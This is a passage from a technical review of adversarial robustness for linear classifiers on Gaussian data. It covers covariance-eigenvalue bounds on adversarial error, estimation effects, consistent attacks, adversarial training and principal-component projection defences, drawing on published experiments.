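Suppose the true class covariance is the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue is 1, and let Σ̂ be the sample covariance of n Gaussian inputs. The eigenvalues of Σ̂ are not all close to 1 unless d/n is small. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a classical theorem of random matrix theory, they fill the range from

(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

as n and d grow at a fixed ratio below 1. With d/n = 0.25, for example 3,136 images of 784 pixels, they run from about 0.25 to 2.25. The estimated eigenvalue spread is then 9, although the true spread is 1.

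For these data, the standardised shift of every linear classifier is exactly ε, but bounds computed from the sample eigenvalues replace it with 0.67ε and 2ε. With a natural error of 5% and ε = 1, the true adversarial error is 26.0%, and the computed lower and upper bounds are 16.4% and 63.9%. Even with 100 samples per dimension, the sample eigenvalues range from 0.81 to 1.21. With fewer samples than dimensions, some eigenvalues of Σ̂ are zero, so the upper bound on the adversarial error is 100%.

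Estimation error tends to widen the interval between the bounds, which is the safe direction. The largest eigenvalue of Σ̂ is the maximum of vᵀΣ̂v over all unit vectors v, and for each fixed v, vᵀΣ̂v equals vᵀΣv on average. The average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages, so the largest sample eigenvalue is too high on average. By the same argument, the smallest is too low.

### The variance along a trained weight vector

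Inserting the estimates directly into the exact formula for the adversarial error avoids the eigenvalues, but it can underestimate the error if the estimates come from the data that trained the classifier. For example, again with Σ = I, ‖μ‖ = 2 and d/n = 0.25, suppose the learner uses the estimated Fisher's discriminant, Σ̂⁻¹μ̂. Standard limits for the inverse of Σ̂ give the following values for ε = 1.

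| | Best classifier | Learned classifier, true values | Learned classifier, estimated from its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation along θ | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Standardised shift | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Natural error | 2.3% | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial error | 15.9% | 24.8% | 14.8% |

The learned classifier gives more weight to directions in which the training sample happened to vary little, so the variance estimated from the training data is too low along those directions. This makes the estimated shift a third too large. The natural error estimated from the same data is also too low, by enough to outweigh the overestimated shift, so the estimated adversarial error is 10 points too low.

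Held-out inputs solve this problem. One computes their scores and measures the variance within each class, which requires estimating a single variance rather than a d-by-d matrix. 1,000 inputs give the standard deviation to within about 2%, whatever d is. For a given classifier, the exact formula is therefore easier to estimate than the eigenvalue bounds.

### The cost of learning a robust classifier

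In the table, learning from finite data raises the adversarial error by 9 points. Dan and colleagues determine how fast this excess shrinks with more data for the best learning method. Their result depends on the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

R = 2√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z))

where z is the vector of length at most ε that makes R smallest. It is the shift with which an attacker brings the class means as close together as possible, measured in standard deviations. The lowest adversarial error of any classifier is Φ(−R/2). Without an attack, z = 0 and R is the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio, which determines the lowest natural error in the same way.

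Two problems with the same ordinary ratio can have very different minimum adversarial errors under the same attack. In the earlier worked example, with Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and μ = (1, 0.2), the ordinary ratio is 4.47. An attack with ε = 0.18 reduces it to 1.97, which gives a minimum adversarial error of 16.2%. If instead Σ = I and ‖μ‖ = √5, the ordinary ratio is again 4.47, but the same attack reduces it only to 4.11, and the minimum adversarial error is 2.0%.

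Dan and colleagues' learning method estimates μ and Σ, solves for z using the estimates, and takes Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ) as the weight vector. They prove that its adversarial error exceeds the lowest possible by at most the order of

e^(−R²/8) · R · d/n

and that no method can improve on this rate except in lower-order terms. The eigenvalues of Σ enter the rate only through R, so a wide spread does not by itself make learning slower. The exponential factor is the height of the normal density at −R/2, apart from a constant. It falls from 0.61 at R = 2 to 0.14 at R = 4.

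The excess shrinks like 1/n even though the errors in μ̂ and Σ̂ shrink only like 1/√n. The best weight vector maximises the standardised margin (θᵀμ − ε‖θ‖)/√(θᵀΣθ), and near a maximum a small error in direction reduces the margin only in proportion to the square of the error.

Dan and colleagues ran a simulation to compare their method with an earlier one by Schmidt and colleagues, which uses the estimated mean μ̂ as the weight vector. The simulation had 50 dimensions, Σ = I and attacks of up to 0.1 per coordinate. They trained both methods on between 50 and 12,800 samples and averaged the results over 10 repetitions. The excess error of the earlier method levelled off above zero. With more data, its weights approach μ, which is the best direction without an attack but not against attacks on each coordinate.

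Kumano obtains a 1/n rate for a different learner, a transformer with linear attention that receives n labelled examples as part of its input and does not update its weights. For suitable weights, its adversarial error approaches the lowest possible error on every task in a family of Gaussian tasks that differ only by a rotation. The transformer needs at least as many layers as there are distinct eigenvalues of Σ whose eigenvectors carry class signal, because the robust optimum is a combination of μ, Σμ, Σ²μ and so on, with one term for each such eigenvalue. This model, too, needs more examples for robust prediction than for ordinary prediction at the same excess error.

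### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

Some of a learned classifier's vulnerability arises only because it differs from the true rule. To isolate this part, Vilucchio and colleagues draw all inputs from one Gaussian distribution, N(0, Σ), rather than a separate distribution for each class. A true weight vector θ⋆ determines the labels through the score θ⋆ᵀx. In the simplest version, the label is the sign of this score. The learner has a different weight vector, θ.

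They define a consistent attack as a perturbation δ within the budget that changes the classifier's output but leaves the true score unchanged. Many other perturbations change the true score but not its sign, and so preserve the true label. Counting only consistent attacks therefore underestimates the vulnerability to label-preserving attacks. Counting all attacks overestimates it, because some of them change the true label.

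For linear rules, the true score stays the same exactly when θ⋆ᵀδ = 0. Write θ as a multiple of θ⋆ plus a part θ⊥ perpendicular to it. Then θᵀδ = θ⊥ᵀδ, because the multiple of θ⋆ contributes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to ε‖θ⊥‖ in absolute value. To flip the output, the attacker must cancel the score θᵀx, so a consistent attack on x exists if and only if

ε‖θ⊥‖ ≥ |θᵀx|

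If θ points along θ⋆, then θ⊥ = 0 and no consistent attack exists. For perturbations bounded in another norm, the dual-norm distance from θ to the nearest multiple of θ⋆ replaces ‖θ⊥‖.

Since θᵀx is Gaussian with mean zero and variance θᵀΣθ, the probability that a random input has a consistent attack is

2Φ(ε‖θ⊥‖ / √(θᵀΣθ)) − 1

For an unrestricted attacker, the full length ‖θ‖ replaces ‖θ⊥‖ in both the condition and the formula. The argument of Φ is then the standardised shift s, so the Rayleigh inequality applies directly:

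2Φ(ε/√λ_max) − 1 ≤ P(an attack can flip the output) ≤ 2Φ(ε/√λ_min) − 1

With standard deviations between 0.5 and 2 and ε = 1, these bounds are 38.3% and 95.4%.

Let ρ = ‖θ⊥‖/‖θ‖, the sine of the angle between θ and θ⋆. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that, for noiseless labels, the error under consistent attacks with budget ε equals the ordinary adversarial error with budget ρε. They also show that this error is at least ρ times the ordinary adversarial error with budget ε, so it is at least 87% as large when the angle is 60 degrees.

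### One cloud or two classes

The same shift causes more errors in this model than in the model with two Gaussian classes. Here the inputs form a single cloud, and the boundary passes through its densest region however accurate the classifier is. With two classes, a low natural error requires the class means to lie far from the boundary, so few inputs are close enough for an attack to push them across it.

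The natural error in the single cloud depends only on the correlation c between the true score and the classifier's score. It is arccos(c)/π, so c = cos(πP_e). The adversarial error follows from the formulas of Vilucchio and colleagues:

P'_e = 2P(Z₁ > 0, Z₂ ≤ s)

where Z₁ and Z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation c. This increases with s, so inserting ε/√λ_max and ε/√λ_min again gives a lower and an upper eigenvalue bound for a known natural error. The curve has a different shape, however. For a natural error of 5%, a shift of 0.1 raises the error to 10.0% in the single cloud, compared with 6.1% for two classes. A shift of 0.5 raises it to 38.3%, compared with 12.6%.

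The limit on the rise in error also fails for the single cloud. For two Gaussian classes, an attack with s = 1 adds at most 38.3 percentage points to the error. In the single cloud, a classifier identical to the true rule makes no natural errors, but the same attack makes it misclassify 68.3% of inputs. None of these attacks is consistent, since any perturbation that flips this classifier's output also changes the true score.

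### Power-law spectra

The eigenvalues of real images often fall roughly as a power of their rank. Vilucchio and colleagues study this case by setting the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−β), so that a larger β gives a steeper spectrum, and scaling the eigenvalues to sum to d. They place the true rule on the top eigenvector and give the classifier a cosine of 0.5 with that rule. They spread the rest of the classifier's weight evenly over either the next ten eigenvectors or all the remaining ones.

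For d = 128 and ε = 1, their formula gives these probabilities that a consistent attack exists:

| β | Largest eigenvalue | Other weight on eigenvectors 2 to 11 | Other weight on eigenvectors 12 to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| 1 | 23.6 | 22.2% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 78.2 | 14.4% | 15.5% |

The eigenvalue spread rises from 1 to 16,384 down the table, but the classifiers become less vulnerable. Because the total variance is fixed, a steeper spectrum puts more of it along the top eigenvector. Both classifiers have a quarter of their squared length along that eigenvector, so the Rayleigh quotient is at least a quarter of the largest eigenvalue, and the standardised shift falls.

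Weight on the tail is always more dangerous, because it gives the attacker the same ‖θ⊥‖ but adds less variance to the score. The argument of Φ is 23% larger for the tail weights at β = 1 and 8% larger at β = 2. The gap closes as β grows further, because the top eigenvector then supplies almost all the variance for both classifiers.

The benefit of a steep spectrum depends on where the true rule lies. If it lies on the last eigenvector instead, and the classifier spreads its other weight over eigenvectors 12 to 127, the probability of a consistent attack at β = 1 is 82%, higher than with equal eigenvalues.

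Vilucchio and colleagues checked the power-law formula in 16, 128 and 1,024 dimensions, each time drawing 10,000 inputs and counting how many satisfied the existence condition. They used 1,000 inputs for the checks with equal eigenvalues. The formula is exact for Gaussian inputs in any dimension, so the results can differ from it only by sampling error, which is at most about half a percentage point for 10,000 inputs. The weight vectors were fixed in advance, so these checks do not test learned classifiers.

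### Classifiers trained on a finite sample

Vilucchio and colleagues assume equal eigenvalues and let n and d grow with n/d fixed. The learner minimises the loss on attacked inputs plus an L2 penalty. In the limit, all the error rates depend only on the length of θ and its inner product with θ⋆, which the theory predicts from n/d, the penalty and the attack strength used in training.

They report good agreement between the predictions and 10 simulated training runs at d = 500. With n = d, standard training and very little regularisation, an attack with a standardised shift of about 1 was enough to flip half the labels.

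More data reduced every kind of error. The error under consistent attacks fell faster than the ordinary adversarial error because the learned weights turned towards θ⋆, which left a smaller θ⊥ for the attacker to exploit. But θ⊥ does not vanish at any finite n/d. Even the best possible learner remains at some angle to the true rule, and its natural error falls only in proportion to d/n. Consistent attacks are therefore unavoidable in this model, though they would not be for every kind of true rule. If the true weights can take only a few discrete values, for instance, a learner with enough data may recover them exactly.

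A second model adds irrelevant directions. The true rule depends on d hidden variables, the learner sees p features that are noisy linear functions of them, and the attacker changes only the hidden variables. The attacker cannot exploit weight on features unrelated to the hidden variables, but that weight still increases the variance of the score, which makes a successful attack less likely. As p grew over a moderate range, errors caused purely by consistent attacks became somewhat more common, but total error under these attacks fell because natural accuracy improved. A network with one hidden layer of 256 units showed the same pattern. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that both trends reverse for linear classifiers when p becomes extremely large, so having more features than necessary does not reliably improve or reduce robustness.

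### Directions that adversarial training can defend cheaply

Models with equal eigenvalues don't show much of what adversarial training can do. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to a single Gaussian cloud whose covariance has unequal eigenvalues. It also allows larger simulated attacks in some directions than in others during training, so that training can concentrate the classifier's defence. The predictions agree well with simulations at d = 1,000.

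If all features have the same variance, adversarial training provably has the same natural and adversarial errors as standard training in the limit of abundant data. The differences shrink at least as fast as d/n. The most accurate direction is then also the most robust one, as it is for two balanced classes with isotropic covariance.

When two groups of features are equally useful for predicting the label but differ in robustness, the choice of defence has a lasting effect. Concentrating the defence on the fragile group makes the learner rely less on those features. The attacker can then change the classification of fewer correctly classified inputs, but the natural error rises because the learner gives up useful information. The net effect on adversarial error depends on the attacker's budget. If the budget is zero, the defence only reduces accuracy.

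Defending against attacks in some directions requires no such sacrifice. Tanner and colleagues compared attacks concentrated in directions perpendicular to the true weight vector with attacks concentrated along it. For perpendicular attacks, sufficiently strong adversarial training reduced the adversarial error to the natural error. For attacks along the true weight vector, the adversarial error was lowest at a particular training strength and rose when training was stronger.

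So a direction's eigenvalue affects how much it needs defending, and its alignment with the true rule affects how much accuracy is lost by defending it. High-variance directions need little protection. Defending a low-variance direction perpendicular to the true rule sacrifices almost no accuracy, because the learner put weight on it only by fitting noise in a finite sample. This is the overfitted tilt that Tanay and Griffin described. Defending a low-variance direction that helps to predict the label sacrifices a lot of accuracy, and Fisher's discriminant relies on such a direction in the worked example.

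A learner does not know in advance which directions are robust and which are fragile. Tanner and colleagues find that defending all directions equally still works well, because a uniform defence reduces the fragile features most and hardly affects the robust ones.

Tanner and colleagues also examine power-law spectra and find that a steeper spectrum leaves more features fragile, which appears to contradict the table above. The results differ because the variances are scaled differently. Tanner and colleagues set the i-th variance to i^(−β), so a larger β shrinks every variance except the first. Vilucchio and colleagues hold the total variance fixed, so a larger β also increases the first variance, which in their example belongs to the true rule. Predicting robustness from the exponent therefore also requires knowing the spectrum's overall scale and the position of the true rule.

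Low-dimensional data are an extreme case, since most directions have no variance. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary along only about 14 dimensions, and that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, vary along about 35. The images may lie on a curved surface, so these estimates may differ from the number of nonzero eigenvalues. For their model of low-dimensional data, Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that adversarial training can find classifiers that are both accurate and robust without information about the low-dimensional structure.

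Adversarial training and L2 regularisation give the same family of weight vectors for Gaussian classes with unlimited samples, but they differ when data are finite. Tanner and colleagues tuned the L2 penalty to minimise the natural error and found that the result still depended on the attack strength used in training. For weak attacks, they approximate adversarial training by a penalty on both the length of θ and its squared length, with coefficients that depend on the data.

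The covariance also affects how training proceeds. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each new sample. For two Gaussian classes whose covariance matrices share the same eigenvectors, it derives differential equations that predict the adversarial loss throughout training and become more accurate as d grows. Its more detailed results are for regression on a single Gaussian cloud. In that setting, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best weights, although one exists for ordinary regression without noise. Choosing each step to reduce the adversarial loss as much as possible can also be inefficient, and unequal covariance eigenvalues are one of the two main reasons. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression whose penalty depends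 on the attack budget and the learning rate.

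## Attack experiments on linear models

The simulations described so far drew their inputs from the distributions that the theory assumes. Experiments on real data can test how well the formulas hold without that assumption. No attack within the budget ε can be stronger than the perturbation δ* = −εyθ/‖θ‖, which lowers every signed distance as far as possible. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual numerical search, can at best match it. So if an eigenvalue bound and a measured attack differ greatly, either an extreme eigenvalue was a poor substitute for the Rayleigh quotient, or the distances are not normally distributed, or the attack was weak.

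No published experiment appears to compare the eigenvalue bounds with attacks on real data. The comparison would take little work, and some older experiments include most of what it requires.

### From the attack to the bound

For a trained two-class model and a budget ε, the comparison takes four steps:

1. Run the attack on held-out inputs and count the share that the model then misclassifies.
2. Compute the signed distance yθᵀx/‖θ‖ of every held-out input and count the share that is at most ε. This is the exact adversarial error on the sample, and it needs no attack.
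3. Measure the standard deviation r of the distances within each class. Insert it, with the counted natural error P of the class, into Φ(ε/r + Φ⁻¹(P)), and average over the classes.
4. Compute the largest and smallest eigenvalues of each class covariance, and repeat step 3 with their square roots in place of r.

The exact count minus the attack's count measures how weak the attack is. The difference between the Gaussian formula and the exact count measures the departure from normality, apart from sampling error (a standard error of 0.9 percentage points with 2,000 inputs and an adversarial error of 20%). The difference between the Gaussian formula and each bound measures how loose the Rayleigh step is. If a class has no natural errors in the sample, Φ⁻¹(P) is minus infinity, and one has to use the mean distance in step 3 instead.

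In the worked example with Σ = diag(1, 0.01), μ = (1, 0.2) and ε = 0.18, the weights (1, 8) have an exact adversarial error of 18.5%, and the bounds are 3.2% and 40.9%. An attacker who moves both coordinates equally far, using a perturbation of the same total length ε, causes an error of only 12.8%. This is also within the bounds, so checking the attack against them alone would not show that it missed almost a third of the errors.

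Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and on a black background δ* would push many pixels below the minimum. An attack that stays within these limits is therefore weaker than δ*, so the exact count in step 2 becomes an upper bound on what it can achieve.

### Attacks that fall short

On a two-class linear model, the gradient of the loss at every input is a multiple of θ. Starting from the unperturbed input, PGD therefore moves straight towards δ* and reaches it once its steps add up to ε. A random starting point makes the attack slightly weaker. *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks* (Al-Najjar and Megyeri, 2022) used 100 steps of length 0.025ε from random starting points, which in 784 dimensions are almost perpendicular to θ. On a two-class linear model, a search with these settings would end about 10 degrees from the best direction and achieve 98.6% of the best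 attack's effect.

Rounding can even stop the attack from moving. If the model's confidence in the correct label is so high that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the computed gradient can be zero. The distances in step 2 do not have this problem.

A common shortcut is to step along the sign of the gradient, which is the best attack when each coordinate has its own limit. Rescaled to L2 length ε, the step is −εy sign(θ)/√d. It lowers the score by ε‖θ‖₁/√d, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, whereas δ* lowers it by ε‖θ‖. The sign step therefore achieves a fraction

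‖θ‖₁ / (√d‖θ‖)

of the optimal effect. The fraction is 1 if all weights have the same magnitude, and close to 1/√d if one weight dwarfs the rest. For independent Gaussian weights with mean zero it is about √(2/π), or 0.80, because that is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. The sign step then does as much damage as the best attack with a budget of 0.80ε. For two Gaussian classes with a natural error of 5% and a standardised shift of 1, it raises the error to about 20%, and the best attack raises it to 26%.

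Random noise of length ε typically has about 1/√d of the optimal effect (3.6% for 784 pixels) and is as likely to help the classifier as to hurt it. In the same example, noise raises the error from 5.00% to 5.01%. An attacker who can choose between a noise vector and its opposite raises the error to 5.3%.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a general result for affine classifiers, which are linear classifiers with an offset. If the attacker can search only a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, the shortest perturbation that flips the label is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest unrestricted one, and it may still be hard to see. For a single random direction (m = 1), the theorem's bounds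 are very wide. With two classes, the required length is between 0.31√d and 33√d times the distance to the boundary with a probability of at least 70%. The normal approximation gives a median of about 1.5√d times that distance.

Weak attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points, on a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and therefore a curved boundary. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the model's accuracy without an attack was 90.0%. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255, accuracy was 82.9% under SPSA and 69.1% under PGD. At 32/255, it was 49.3% under SPSA and 12.7% under PGD. PGD may also miss adversarial examples when the boundary is curved, and its results are harder to check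 against an exact distance than they are for a linear model.

### Constant pixels and the upper bound

Step 4 fails on the MNIST digits before one chooses a classifier. The digits are in the middle of the image, and some border pixels are black in every training image, so λ_min is zero and the upper bound is 100% for every classifier with any natural errors. Even more pixels are constant within a single class, since a digit such as 1 uses less of the image.

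Deleting the constant pixels does not help much, because many combinations of the remaining pixels barely vary. Al-Najjar and Megyeri found that 16 principal components carry 75% of the variation in MNIST, 53 carry 90%, and 458 carry 99.9%. Components 17 to 53 carry 0.4% each on average, and the last 326 carry 0.0003% each. Even these averages differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so the shifts in the two bounds would differ by a factor of more than 30.

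An upper bound of 100% is too pessimistic for a classifier that gives the constant pixels no weight, but *SOAR* (2020) describes how training can leave their weights at arbitrary values. In its example, the training inputs for a linear regression model are zero in every coordinate except the first. The gradient for the other weights is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. These weights don't affect predictions for ordinary inputs, but they lengthen θ, which brings the boundary closer to every input.

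The effect can be large. Suppose there are 784 coordinates, the useful weight is 1, and the starting values have standard deviation 0.1. The useless weights then have a combined length of about 2.8, so θ is about three times as long as it would be if they were zero, and every input is about a third as far from the boundary. Starting the weights at zero avoids this, and an L2 penalty removes it if training runs long enough. Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines did not have the problem either, because a support vector machine's weight vector is a combination of training inputs.

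If θ lies in a smaller subspace, only the variances within that subspace matter. One can then replace λ_min with the smallest variance of the class along any direction in the subspace, which makes the upper bound informative again. Projecting the inputs onto a few high-variance components before training guarantees that θ lies in such a subspace.

### Projecting onto the leading components

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) reports the most detailed measurements of such a projection on linear models. Bhagoji and colleagues projected MNIST images onto their k leading principal components and trained linear support vector machines on the result. Each of the ten classes had a weight vector w_t, and the classifier chose the class with the highest score. The boundary between the true class y and another class t is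 perpendicular to w_y − w_t, so the theory applies to each pair of classes, and the best attack goes to the nearest of the nine boundaries. They computed this attack exactly and applied it to the whole pipeline, including the projection.

Without a projection, the classifier was 91.5% accurate, and attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5 flipped 99.0% of the correctly classified images. With a projection to k = 80, attacks with the same budget flipped 19.8%. The budget at which half the test set was misclassified rose from 0.16 to 0.95. Accuracy fell to 90.6%, a loss of 0.9 points, although a summary table in the paper lists the loss as 0.22%. The projection helped less on a dataset of smartphone sensor readings from people walking, sitting or lying down. With 70 of 561 components, the share flipped at a budget of 0.5 fell from 77.3% to 48.3%, and accuracy fell from 96.7% to 94.4%.

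Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the gain to the size of the weights. For components to have equal influence on the score, their weights must be proportional to 1/√λ_i, so a low-variance component needs a large weight. Fisher's discriminant uses the weight μ_i/λ_i, which gives the same rule when μ_i is proportional to √λ_i, meaning that every component has the same class signal in standard deviations. The measured weights of the MNIST classifier followed this trend, and many of the largest were on components with very little variance. The leading component was an exception and had the largest weight. It is strongly aligned with the difference between the class means, as expected when the components come from the pooled covariance.

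These published numbers are also enough for a rough version of step 3. If the distance to the nearest wrong class is roughly Gaussian, the natural error and one measured point on the attack curve determine the distance's mean and standard deviation, and the formula predicts the rest of the curve. The table fits the standard deviation to the budgets for 50% misclassification on MNIST and to the results at a budget of 0.5 on the sensor data. The measured column adds the natural errors back in, because Bhagoji and colleagues report attack success only on correctly classified inputs.

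| Data and components | Fitted standard deviation | Budget | Gaussian formula | Measured adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all | 0.12 | 0.3 | 88.5% | 87.7% |
| MNIST, all | 0.12 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| MNIST, 80 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 26.6% | 27.3% |
| Sensors, all | 0.19 | 0.65 | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Sensors, 70 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 92.2% | 90.6% |

The formula is accurate to within one percentage point on MNIST and four on the sensor data. If the 50% in the MNIST experiment refers only to correctly classified images, the largest error there is also about four points. This comparison tests only the shape of the curve, since the standard deviation is fitted and the calculation treats all the classes as one. But the fitted values agree with the theory's explanation of the defence. On MNIST, the projection increased the standard deviation sixfold and hardly changed the natural error, so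 the standardised shift fell to a sixth of its previous value. On the sensor data, the standard deviation rose by a factor of only 1.6.

The eigenvalue bounds would have been almost useless for the undefended MNIST classifier. The upper bound is 100%, and the lower bound at a budget of 0.5 is at most about 25% if the fitted value of 0.72 is roughly right, because some direction then has a standard deviation at least that large. The measured error was 99%. Almost all of the gap between the lower bound and the measured error comes from the Rayleigh step, because the attack was exact and the Gaussian curve fits well.

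In a further experiment, the attacker did not know about the projection and used the weights of the undefended classifier. At a budget of 0.5 and k = 80, this attack flipped only 2% of the images, compared with 19.8% for the exact attack on the same model. The perturbation lay mostly along low-variance components, which the projection deletes. Testing with this attack alone would have overstated the defence's effect at that budget by a factor of about ten.

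*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) later dismissed the defence as ineffective against attackers who know about it. That criticism concerns image classification in general and does not overturn the result for linear support vector machines, for which no stronger L2 attack exists. The gains on neural networks were smaller. On a network with two hidden layers, a projection with k = 40 reduced the success rate of the strongest attack that Bhagoji and colleagues tried from about 90% to 63.8% at a budget of 1.5. On one convolutional network, they found only a marginal improvement.

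In the worked example, keeping only the wide coordinate gives an adversarial error of 20.6%, better than Fisher's discriminant (26.6%) but worse than the robust optimum (16.2%), which still gives the narrow coordinate some weight. Bhagoji and colleagues also propose a gradual version, called anti-whitening, which multiplies each component by a power of its standard deviation before training. For Gaussian classes, an L2 penalty on the transformed inputs changes the ridge weights from μ_i/(λ_i + τ) to

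μ_i / (λ_i + τλ_i^(−c))

where c > 0 sets the strength of the transformation. As λ_i goes to zero, the ridge weight levels off at μ_i/τ, and this one goes to zero. They tested anti-whitening only on neural networks, where it did slightly better than a projection.

Al-Najjar and Megyeri repeated the projection experiment in 2022 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using PGD with an L2 budget of 1. Their models included a purely linear one. For comparison, they trained one model that learned its own projection and another with a random projection. With ordinary training, the principal-component models were more robust than both, and robustness was highest at an intermediate number of components. With very few components, the linear model that learned its own projection had higher natural accuracy than the principal-component one. It could have learned the principal-component projection too, but ordinary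 training did not favor that projection.

Projection helps less when the classifier is already trained against the attack. If adversarial training finds the weights with the least possible adversarial error, restricting them to a subspace cannot lower that error. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) found that adding a principal-component layer to adversarially trained nonlinear networks markedly lowered both their natural accuracy and their accuracy under PGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Al-Najjar and Megyeri trained against per-pixel attacks and found that projection improved accuracy only under L2 and L1 attacks (L1 limits the sum of the absolute changes). Accuracy under per-pixel attacks stayed about the same.

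### Regularisation and dimension

In *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2019) studied how an L2 penalty affects logistic regression on MNIST threes and sevens. They measured the average distance to the boundary divided by √n, where n is the number of pixels, and did not run attacks. The penalty that gave the best accuracy gave poor robustness. As the penalty rose, the distance kept growing and accuracy tended to fall, as expected from the ridge form.

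They also found that the distance converges much more slowly during training than accuracy does. One can calculate why from their second dataset, two Gaussian classes with means √n apart and standard deviation 2 in every direction. With n = 784, the best boundary is 14 from each class mean. A boundary only 8 away has a natural error of Φ(−4), or 0.003%, so accuracy on a test set of 2,000 inputs will almost always be 100%. Stopping training at that point, because accuracy has stopped improving, leaves the classifier with only 57% of the distance it could have reached.

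Megyeri and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the fragility of linear models in high dimensions. The distance from the point (1, …, 1) to a random hyperplane through the origin stays bounded as n grows, whereas the best hyperplane is √n away. They suspect that training has trouble finding the rare distant hyperplanes because it starts from a random one. But the covariance of their Gaussian data has equal eigenvalues, so the standardised shift is ε/2 for every classifier. A random hyperplane close to the class means is then fragile only to the extent that it is inaccurate. The argument is stronger when a classifier can be accurate and still lie close to the data, which requires either unequal eigenvalues or, as in the previous paragraph, a natural error too small to measure.

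Their MNIST results do not show a harmful effect of dimension either. They rescaled the images to sizes from 10 by 10 to 36 by 36 pixels, and the normalised distance hardly changed. The ordinary L2 distance thus grew roughly with √n, by a factor of 3.6. A fixed L2 budget becomes weaker as the resolution rises, because the standard deviation along θ grows too.

The effect of dimension also depends on whether the learner and the attacker use the same measure of size. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) shows that extra features can make a linear regression model either more or less robust. According to *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), they make the model less robust when the learner picks the weights with the smallest L2 norm but the attacker has a limit per coordinate. An upper bound on the damage then grows with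 the square root of the number of features, the same factor as in the upper eigenvalue bound for such attackers. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) likewise reports that, for linear classifiers of MNIST under exact per-pixel attacks, the gap between training and test error grew with the number of dimensions and shrank under a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

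### Natural accuracy after adversarial training

Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, trained linear classifiers against per-coordinate attacks far larger than the class mean. The experiments measured natural accuracy, so they are not evidence about robustness. In one dimension, with μ = 1 and σ = 1, training against a budget of 20 still gave a natural accuracy of 84.06%, compared with the highest possible 84.13%.

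The linear loss −yθx that Hayes analyses explains this. Under attack, the average gradient step for θ is the learning rate times μ − ε sign(θ). When ε exceeds μ, a positive θ moves down at a speed proportional to ε − μ, and a negative θ moves up at a speed proportional to ε + μ. The weight therefore oscillates around zero but is positive for a fraction (ε + μ)/(2ε) of the steps. With μ = 1, this is 83% for ε = 1.5 and 52.5% for ε = 20. In one dimension, any positive weight gives the best natural accuracy, so stopping training at a random step is more likely than not to produce the best classifier.

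That classifier has no robustness to the attack used in training. With a budget of 20, the attack moves every input across the boundary, and the adversarial error is 100% to within rounding. Hayes makes no claim about robustness and presents the result as a warning against drawing conclusions about real data from this model. A deep network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with a budget of 127/255 per pixel, half the full range, did no better than guessing even on unperturbed images. The experiments show why work on the spectral bounds should measure error under attack, since natural accuracy after adversarial training does not indicate the size of that error.

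### Projections that resist per-coordinate attacks

Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, ask which projection best preserves the data while limiting how far an attacker can move the projected point. The limit makes no difference for an L2 attacker, because any projection onto a subspace leaves a perturbation of length ε intact if it lies within the subspace. The best choice is then ordinary principal component analysis. At least against an attacker who knew about it, the projection of Bhagoji and colleagues therefore worked by making the learner choose a weight vector along which the data vary more, rather than by shrinking the attack.

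For a per-coordinate attacker, the choice of subspace does matter. Let κ now stand for the greatest L2 length that a perturbation with coordinates between −1 and 1 can have after the projection (not for the eigenvalue spread). It lies between 1 and √d. If θ lies in the subspace, then

‖θ‖₁ ≤ κ‖θ‖

because ‖θ‖₁ is the largest inner product of θ with such a perturbation, and only the projected part of the perturbation contributes to it. The factor √d in the upper eigenvalue bound for per-coordinate attacks therefore drops to κ.

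Awasthi and colleagues show that finding the best such subspace exactly is computationally intractable in general, because the problem includes a hard version of sparse principal component analysis. They give polynomial-time algorithms that come within constant factors of both the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest κ. They transformed CIFAR-10 images into 1,024 frequency coefficients per colour channel and found 200-dimensional subspaces that retain more than 99% of the signal, with κ between 19 and 21, compared with a maximum of 32. The attacker's limit in this example applies to each frequency coefficient, not each pixel.

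Sparse components are one way to keep κ low. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares ordinary components with sparse ones that keep about 5% of their weights, and finds that the sparse ones make classifiers more robust. On MNIST, 5% is 39 pixels, so the absolute weights of a component of length 1 sum to at most √39, or about 6.2, compared with up to 28 for a component that uses all 784 pixels.

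### How concentrated are real images?

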